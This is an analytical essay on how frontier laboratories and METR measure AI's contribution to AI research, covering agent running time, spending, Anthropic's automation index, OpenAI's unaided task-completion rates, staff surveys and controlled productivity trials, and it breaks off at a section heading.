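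For a laboratory, a good idea is one that gets into a main training run, and OpenAI describes the goal of much of its research this way. The number of such improvements would be a better measure of value than lines of code, and it could rise at a different rate.

Code volume has also risen sharply outside the laboratories. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. The world's software is probably not improving 14 times as fast.

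Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic because engineers had eight times as much code to check. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Authorship records leave out review work, whether done by humans or AI, because approving a change adds no lines of code.

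If AI reviewers do more of the checking, human review will delay code less, but Google's description of its code as approved by engineers may also come to mean less. How much people still need to check depends on the quality of the code. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. Researchers at OpenAI were still complaining in November about "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

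### Counting agents and their hours

Agents increasingly do work that leaves no merged code. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output.

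Part of the effect is that people ask each other for help less often. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal support channels fell by more than half from January, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования*. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

The simplest record of agent use is the number of agents running at once. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had roughly 30,000 in August 2026. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported that by mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 4 agents at a time, and more than 10% were running at least 16. These counts partly depend on how the software divides up its work. If an agent splits a task among ten subagents, the count rises by ten even if the task is no larger.

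Running time partly avoids that problem. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent activity as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. By October, the figure was 5.7 per researcher, which Infobae reports was 11 times the May level.

The August and October figures have different denominators, because the October one is per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure comes to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, so agent use grew more than the two published numbers suggest. But an agent-workday measures only running time. Eight hours could produce something that would have taken a person a week, or nothing usable.

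### What spending shows

OpenAI also reports what its researchers' use of agents would cost at list prices. The investor Tunguz gives the earliest figure, for late March 2026, on his blog. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the October ones from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November. "Researcher" here includes everyone in the research organisation, even people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

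| Date (2026) | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | not given | Tunguz |
| July | $162 | not given | Finance.ua |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | OpenAI |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | TechRadar |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | OpenAI |

At $2,400 a day, a customer would pay about $876,000 a year. OpenAI's cost is presumably lower, but computing power is scarce, and the company could instead use it for experiments or sell it. Letting this use continue is therefore better evidence that OpenAI values the agents than a statement from its executives would be.

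Spending on agents is weaker evidence of results. Median spending rose about 170-fold between late March and October, while the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help doubled between March and October. Staff were also giving agents many more tasks, so the extra spending wasn't necessarily wasted, but its growth doesn't measure the growth in output.

Prices also complicate the comparison. If researchers switch to a more expensive model, their spending rises even if the agents do the same work, and a price cut can hide growth in the work agents do. OpenAI's agent running time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, while median spending grew about 15-fold between July and October alone. More expensive models and agents that process more text per hour may each explain part of the difference. Part of it could also come from using the median, which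 doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend.

In October a researcher at the 90th percentile used agents almost 10 times as much as the median researcher. The ratio had been nearly 12 in mid-August and about 7 in September. A fairly small group may therefore direct a large part of the agents' work, but the spending figures don't show whether the same people are responsible for a large part of the progress.

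Incentives can also inflate use. Jacobs reported that Google has tied AI use to performance reviews in some cases. ITPro reported that Microsoft was changing its internal guidance to reduce costs and had joined other companies in cracking down on "tokenmaxxing", or increasing AI use for its own sake. OpenAI's researchers may have no such incentive, but people who don't pay for their agents have less reason to stop one that isn't making progress.

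To judge whether its spending on AI agents is worthwhile, a laboratory has to compare it with what people would need to spend for the same result. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person cost the same for the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR first tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder called the early results underwhelming, but noted that they could be different with the newest models.

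## Ratings of real research work

Records of code and running time don't show how much of a task an agent did or whether the result was good, so someone has to judge individual pieces of work. Anthropic and OpenAI published such judgments in 2026. Anthropic took its rating scale from a list of research tasks that Epoch AI drew up in June, and OpenAI used the same list to sort its agents' work.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

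Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. In the United States they often start from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

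Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) proposes a much finer list for this one line of work, with more than sixty tasks that Epoch AI's researchers collected from earlier studies and by brainstorming. They split tasks whose parts AI might take over at very different times. They also made finer distinctions among tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, because people disagree about those.

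The tasks fall into six categories, which OpenAI summarises roughly like this:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and evaluations, and operate the hardware and the service for users.
- Analyze experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

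Sorting the tasks by stage of training might seem more natural, but jobs such as writing experiment code would then appear under several stages.

The Run category, for example, has three parts, each with its own list of tasks. Work in this category might start with a benchmark and the software and infrastructure for running it, and end with a set of final results. The first part is monitoring training and evaluation runs, which includes catching problems as they appear and correcting faulty runs. The second is keeping large clusters of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults. The third is keeping inference, the running of finished models for users, stable and fast. Much of this is the "babysitting" that one of Owen's participants described.

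Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
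| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also notes that the tasks describe how people do research now. AI systems that share information in other ways might never need to write a memo of key findings, so the rating for that task could stay at 0 without slowing their research. They might also make progress by methods that look nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

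### How Anthropic built its index

Epoch AI rated the tasks from outside the laboratories. The same scale appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, but there the ratings come from the company's own records. Anthropic calls the result the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. IT之家 gives the steps:

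1. Anthropic drew its 15,000 or so tasks from a sample of July's work records, including Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged them in a tree of categories. The 378 finest ones do the detailed sorting, and the other 164 are broader headings. If every task has a place in one of the finest categories, each holds about 40 tasks on average.
3. Claude looked into how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
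4. A separate Claude model, acting as a grader, assigned the levels, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5.

Because the evidence comes from records, the index measures how people at Anthropic work, which isn't quite the same as what Claude can do. If Claude could lead a task but the team doesn't trust it to, the task stays at AL3. If the team then changes its mind, the task moves to AL4 even though the model hasn't changed.

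By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work (AL4), and none of the work was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, with a person still directing closely. The AL4 share was below 1% in February, and Soni gives 1% for March in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so nearly all of the rise took place in the five months to August.

AL5 also seems harder to reach under Anthropic's definition than under Epoch AI's, which allows "little or no human involvement". Anthropic's definition, as Mint describes it, requires the AI to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. An agent that reliably restarts failed jobs on request might meet Epoch AI's definition but not Anthropic's. The absence of AL5 work is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears of how much supervision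 routine tasks still need.

The tasks come from July, but the index also covers earlier months. Anthropic's chart starts in August 2025, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If Claude rated every month on the same July list, the months are comparable, but a July list leaves out work that had disappeared by then. For example, if AI had taken over a job so completely by spring that nobody mentioned it in July's messages, the job would be missing from the list and the index would understate how far automation had gone.

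### How the weights change the result

Turning hundreds of ratings into one percentage requires a weight for each category. The choice of weights can change the percentage a lot, as the example of an invented laboratory with ten tasks shows. The table gives the hours people would need each month without AI.

| Task | Hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Answer technical questions | 10 | AL4 |
| Restart failed jobs | 5 | AL4 |
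| Monitor training runs | 20 | AL4 |
| Write status reports | 5 | AL4 |
| Write experiment code | 60 | AL3 |
| Build training environments | 40 | AL3 |
| Clean datasets | 20 | AL3 |
| Analyse results | 20 | AL3 |
| Plan experiments | 15 | AL3 |
| Choose the research direction | 5 | AL2 |

If every task counts equally, AI leads 40% of the work, or four of the ten tasks. But those four tasks account for only 40 of the 200 hours, so weighting by hours gives 20%.

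Now suppose a better model lets AI lead the writing of experiment code. The equally weighted index rises from 40% to 50%. The index weighted by hours rises from 20% to 50%, because the laboratory's longest task has moved up a level. So two laboratories with identical work could report gains of 10 and 30 points from the same change, depending on which index they use.

By either method above, at least 90% of this laboratory's work is at AL3 or above. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the figure to 50% if its managers think that choosing the research direction matters as much as the other nine tasks combined. Similarly, Anthropic's "more than 90%" could be true even if AI plays only a minor part in a small amount of very consequential work.

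### Steady progress that looks like a jump

AI's abilities may have improved gradually even though the index rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year. The index counts only tasks that have reached a threshold, so it leaves out progress on tasks still below it.

Suppose tasks could score between levels, and a task counted as AL4 once its score reached 4.0. In February, the scores form a bell curve with an average of 3.125, and about two thirds of tasks are within 0.35 of that average. Every task's score then rises by the same amount each month, a little over 0.1.

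| Month | Average score | Share at AL4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3.13 | 0.6% |
| May | 3.45 | 6% |
| August | 3.78 | 26% |
| November | 4.10 | 61% |
| February | 4.43 | 89% |

The starting score and monthly gain are chosen to match Anthropic's two figures, so the later rows are not a forecast. Ability rises at a constant pace, but the share gains 5 points in one quarter, 20 in the next and 35 in the one after. The share then grows more slowly as AI runs out of tasks to move up, and someone watching only the index might think ability had stalled.

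Anthropic's figures are therefore poor evidence that Claude's progress sped up between February and August. They suggest that many tasks were at a similar level early in the year, with AI already doing large parts of them, so a moderate improvement was enough to move a quarter of the work past the threshold. Publishing the share of work at every level for each month would help distinguish this explanation from faster progress. Soni reports that Anthropic plans to release the figures regularly.

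### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI measures how often an agent completes a task that a researcher has given it, using a method explained in its September report. An AI classifier, itself an agent, reviews the work and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI measures a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would have needed to do it. It drops tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its charts leave out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

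In the six months of data before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The November report, OpenAI's second on the subject, gives the rate at which agents finish without a researcher stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
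| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate had therefore at least doubled in seven months.

The agents still failed or needed help more often than not. In September OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because an intern may get directions along the way and OpenAI's definition sets no success rate. But it does not mean that agents could usually be left alone for days.

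The rates differ widely between types of work. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's report, some directly and others through TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of work | Unaided completion |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
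| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Differences in task length may explain some of this spread, since checking on a run probably takes less time than writing inference software. But the gap between monitoring a run and launching one is large, and both belong to Epoch AI's Run category, so a single rating for that category would describe neither well.

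The table also helps explain why agents can be so useful even though they can do so little autonomously. If an agent had to launch a run, monitor it, analyse the results and report them, and its chances of success at each step were independent, it would complete all four without help about 11% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58 × 0.69). But if a researcher steps in only where the agent gets stuck, the agent still does much more of the work than that figure suggests.

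Naam uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, and possibly half of longer ones. Months later, OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the real tasks that take people two to four hours. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, which favours tidy tasks over the messier work that researchers mostly do. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had implied.

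The gap is large enough that Naam is probably right about its direction, but its size is less certain. A researcher may interrupt an agent that was doing fine, perhaps because the plan has changed or a colleague has already found the answer, and the task then no longer counts as unaided. OpenAI also drops tasks with unclear outcomes, which may bias the result the other way by favouring the same tidy work that Naam criticises benchmarks for.

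The more unclear tasks a laboratory drops, the further its reported success rate can be from the true rate. Suppose it reviews 100 tasks, finds a clear outcome for 50 and counts 23 successes. It would report a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 73%, if they all succeeded.

### The tasks people choose to delegate

OpenAI's rates cover only tasks its staff gave to agents, and staff choose those tasks partly by what they expect the agents to be able to do. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved.

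The success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers delegate a larger share of routine tasks. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of both, the success rate is 35%. If they learn from the failures and start delegating nine routine tasks for each difficult one, it rises to 55%.

The overall rate can also stay the same when the agents improve. Suppose they improve to 80% on routine tasks and 30% on difficult ones, and researchers respond by delegating nine difficult tasks for each routine one. The overall rate stays at 35%.

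At OpenAI, the second effect may be stronger. Its September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of that shift, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, as the rates for different types of work suggest. If researchers moved to harder work within each length group, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. OpenAI could check this by calculating October's rate with March's mix of work.

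This problem affects Anthropic's index less, because the index starts from a sample of all the model-development work Anthropic can find in its records. Tasks that nobody delegates to AI stay in the denominator and lower the result.

### Models that rate models

Both companies rely on AI to do the rating. At ten minutes per task, a person would need about 2,500 hours to read the records of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

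A model could rate AI's work too generously. If Claude wrongly raised one in ten AL3 categories to AL4, a true share of 19% would appear as 26%. But the February figure limits how much a constant bias can explain. If half the work had been at AL3 in February, the same error rate would have put about 5% of it at AL4, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. A bias that grew over the period could still explain part of the rise. For example, borderline cases are the easiest to misjudge, and there may have been many more of them by August.

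The records may be a bigger problem. They capture agents' work more fully than people's decisions, so even a fair grader that sees only the records could give AI too much credit. The records could also overstate how often the work succeeds. TechRadar, citing OpenAI's findings, reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. If a mistake surfaces weeks later, a classifier that reads only the original session will already have counted the work as a success.

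Human raters are slower and have biases of their own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team based at Princeton gave frontier agents the main research questions from two AI papers that hadn't come out yet. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both. These reviewers had spent months on the same questions and could spot a bad shortcut, but they also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to understand two results.

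AI reviewers did reasonably well in that experiment. The agents asked other AI systems for reviews as they worked, and those reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. So a model may be able to recognise weak research even when it can't produce strong research. This is mildly encouraging for using models as raters, but the evidence comes from only two papers.

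A laboratory could combine the two approaches by having people rate a random sample and checking how often the model's ratings match theirs. Rating all 378 of Anthropic's most detailed categories at an hour each would take one person about nine and a half weeks. Outsiders may eventually do some of this work, since Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and let them monitor measures such as the index, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But access won't settle every question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also quite unsure how to interpret it.

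### Why the two laboratories' figures don't compare

Anthropic has also published success rates for Claude's work with its staff. On the hardest open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to gentic.news. This looks like a huge lead over OpenAI, whose rate five months later was 46% for tasks of two to four hours.

Anthropic's apparent lead may not be real. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they would take a person, and open-ended tasks don't necessarily take longer. The difference in how the two companies treat human help could matter even more. Anthropic's figure can include successes in which a researcher corrected the agent along the way, but OpenAI's unaided rate excludes them. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved help.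 If that was still true in October, including successes with help would raise OpenAI's rate for those tasks from 35% to over 70%, close to Anthropic's 76%.

Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% either. Anthropic's index includes work that people do themselves, while OpenAI's rate covers only tasks they delegate to agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated only half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks without help. On the other hand, AL4 allows a person to correct the AI along the way. OpenAI would presumably count that as an intervention, so some of the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic would fail OpenAI's test.

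OpenAI and Anthropic both used Epoch AI's list, but OpenAI used the six categories to sort its agents' output, while Anthropic used the levels and drew up its own tasks. A real comparison would need the same task list, weights and rule about human help for both companies, and the same grader reading both sets of records.

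## Staff estimates and controlled trials

Task ratings and success rates don't measure how much more a laboratory's staff get done with AI. The easiest way to find out is to ask them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. A controlled trial is more reliable, because people do some of their work without AI and researchers can compare the results with and without it. So far, trials have found much smaller effects than people report. They have also become harder to run, because fewer people are willing to work without the tools.

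### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about several successive models. Two early surveys, described in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents, as METR (2026) notes in a report on its own survey of technical workers. But a separate 2025 study by Huang and colleagues covered 132 engineers and researchers. Later polls produced much higher figures.

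| Model | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Claude model | Heavy users | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | about 4 times (median) |
| Mythos 5 | Staff who used it | about 6 times (average) |
| Strongest internal model, October 2026 | Staff who used it | about 12 times (average) |

The figures for heavy users come from a post quoted in *wunan's shortform*, though wunan doubted them. The Mythos 5 figure is half the October figure because The Indian Express reports that self-reported productivity had doubled within a few months.

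The figures of 4 and 12 may not be comparable, because the questions seem to have changed. In March, Anthropic asked staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The Indian Express describes the October answers as how productive people were at their work compared with having no AI assistance, while Infobae describes them as how fast people worked. Neither mentions a fixed set of projects. Had the questions stayed the same, the rise would be interesting even if everyone exaggerated, as long as they exaggerated by the same factor both times.

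The March figure is also a median, and the October one seems to be a mean. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. If nine people report an uplift of 3 and one reports 30, the median is 3 and the mean is 5.7.

Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, its framing and the granularity of its questions.

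For its November assessment, METR also saw internal survey results broken down by team and interviewed about 15 key staff. It still found the reports of dramatic uplift "challenging to interpret", according to thezvi, and gave the informal polls very little weight.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, OpenAI reported. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

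If these answers are the most that people would give up, they give a rough estimate of uplift. A team of ten that would give up at most four colleagues thinks six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, implying that each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people. The true gain in individual speed could be smaller, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

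The compute answer is harder to convert because the result depends on how well labour can replace chips. In the production function that gives compute two thirds of the weight, making up for a 30% loss of compute would take an uplift of about 2 if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 7 if it is 0.5. The headcount question mostly avoids this problem because it involves trading one kind of labour for another.

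Differences between the models and companies probably explain only part of the gap between an uplift of 1.7 and one of 12. OpenAI asked about *frontier coding agents*, so respondents could reasonably have imagined falling back on older agents or a chatbot, while Anthropic asked for a comparison with no AI at all. Some people may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are. Dependence on the agents could have pushed the answers up, though, because a team that suddenly loses them could be worse off than one that never had them.

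In its own survey, METR asked a similar question about pay. The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month, and some would have paid more than their entire salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefit of a more productive employee goes mainly to the employer. OpenAI's version is better in that respect because the team that benefits from the agents also pays for them, but the choice was hypothetical. METR suggests repeating the question and then taking away some respondents' access for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully.

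### The trial of 2025

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a randomised controlled trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the results apply to AI tools that are now several generations old.

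Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure:

1. Each developer chose tasks from their own to-do list and split large projects into pieces of an hour or two, for a total of 246 tasks.
2. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. METR randomly assigned each task to one of two groups, one that allowed AI tools and one that didn't.
4. The developers did the work, recorded their screens and reported the time. For tasks with AI, they also estimated how much time it had saved.

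METR then compared the actual times with the predictions. Because developers made their predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, optimism about a task would affect the AI and no-AI groups equally.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The sample was small and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR examined 20 features of the setting that might have contributed to the result, and thought the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

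This trial alone doesn't justify dismissing large self-reported gains, though people often cite it for that purpose. The developers believed they had finished in 20% less time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in October, their true uplift would be about 8 rather than 12. This isn't an estimate of their uplift, because there is no good reason to expect the same factor in a different workplace with much stronger models. But if the true uplift were, say, 2, something other than an error of this size would have to account for most of the difference.

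These developers also knew their code extremely well, so the AI had less to contribute than it might have had on unfamiliar code. Second Thoughts accepts the trial's result but maintains that at least some reports of huge gains elsewhere are real.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Ten people returned from the first trial and 47 joined from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again with random assignment. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR called the data only very weak evidence for how much the effect had grown.

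The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

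If a developer withholds even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI saves half the time. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 10%.

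Randomisation doesn't correct for developers withholding tasks, because it only makes the two groups comparable within the set of tasks submitted. TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that AI sped up the work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted substantial savings. This fits the explanation, since developers had most reason to withhold those tasks. Still, 12% is a small gain for tasks that seemed well suited to AI.

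Other problems arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI, for example in the amount of documentation or tests. Time was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on another job, the task could reasonably count as an hour or as ten minutes.

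METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound for these developers, and it is considering other designs. It could pay more for a shorter and more intensive trial. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from withholding any but might make the work less realistic. Or it could randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to include, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

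A laboratory could run this kind of trial on its own staff without relying on volunteers, but it would have to take agents away from some teams for weeks while competing with other laboratories. If OpenAI's researchers are right about what their agents are worth, taking them away for three months would reduce a team's output about as much as losing 40% of its people.

### Why people report more than trials measure

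Anyone who estimates their own uplift has to imagine doing the same work without AI, which gets harder the longer they use it. The Anthropic employee who had written no code for five months had no recent experience to compare with. Some people may also confuse effort with time, since supervising an agent can feel easier than writing code even when it takes as long.

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, estimates of AI's effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. METR asked how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they produced with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

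One version of the value question asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. A third asked what fraction of last month's value they would have produced in a month without AI. METR designed this version so that its answers would match those to the first. For example, someone who would need two months without AI should say they would produce half as much value in one. But the answers to these two versions differed noticeably.

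Speed and value diverge because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and has enough compute for four experiments, each of which takes 10 hours of work. With AI, each experiment takes 5 hours. The researcher can't run more of them without more chips, so they spend the other 20 hours having AI build ten dashboards for looking at data. Each dashboard takes 2 hours but would have taken 20 by hand. Now there are at least three defensible answers to the question of uplift:

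- **6 times**, because the whole week's work would have taken 240 hours by hand.
- **2 times**, because the original four experiments now take half as long.
- **1.25 times**, if each dashboard is worth a tenth as much as an experiment.

METR guesses that Anthropic's staff tend to answer by considering the tasks they do now. The March poll was meant to prevent this by specifying projects that people would have worked on anyway. But Anthropic says its employees also use Claude for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, and they may not exclude that work when answering a quick poll.

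This shift towards tasks that suit AI biases surveys and trials in opposite directions. Survey respondents give higher estimates because they include tasks they would never have done by hand. Trials measure a smaller effect because participants hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand. The true uplift could therefore lie between the survey and trial results, although neither type of study shows where.

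METR also read seven responses closely, all from people who claimed an uplift of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident both were overstating their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do, and two gave too little information to judge. The seventh probably did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was in speed or output rather than value.

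METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them better calibrated, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR weakly favors the first explanation. The survey could also overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Even accurate individual estimates wouldn't add up to the uplift of the whole company. Anthropic reports a surge in new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. A researcher who writes five proposals instead of one has produced more, but the company gains little if it can test only one. METR therefore recommends asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, how much more value their colleagues produce. They should notice more easily than the researcher that the other four proposals were never tested.

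### Whether a fourfold uplift would be visible

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt tests the March figure by asking what else would have to be true if it were correct. He interprets a fourfold uplift much as he defined his 3x AIs. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for technical staff who get four hours of work done in every hour.

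This is a demanding definition because it covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who does half of the job ten times as fast has an uplift of only 1.8. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing an uplift of 4, even though the company had described the poll as "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". He wrote that if he came to believe it, he would radically shorten his timelines for much more powerful AI. A workforce that was four times as fast should soon be building better models noticeably faster.

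By November there were visible signs of a large uplift. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. His forecast was probably too low, and the lack of visible effects is no longer a good argument against a large uplift. But the doubling doesn't confirm the March poll, because METR's estimate is for October, when staff were using stronger models than in March.

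With Greenblatt's square-root rule and two-fifths weight, an uplift of 12 would make research on algorithms about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.0 times as fast. This is close to what METR found, which makes the October poll look less absurd.

That match could easily be a coincidence. If research on algorithms sped up in full proportion to labour, an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace of progress. If it sped up only by the cube root, as it would if compute had two thirds of the weight and the elasticity were 1, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 43. Both calculations also assume that AI caused the entire acceleration. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish was cautious too, even though he had access to the evidence that the company redacted. In a response quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he wrote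 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

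## Research tests repeated for each new model

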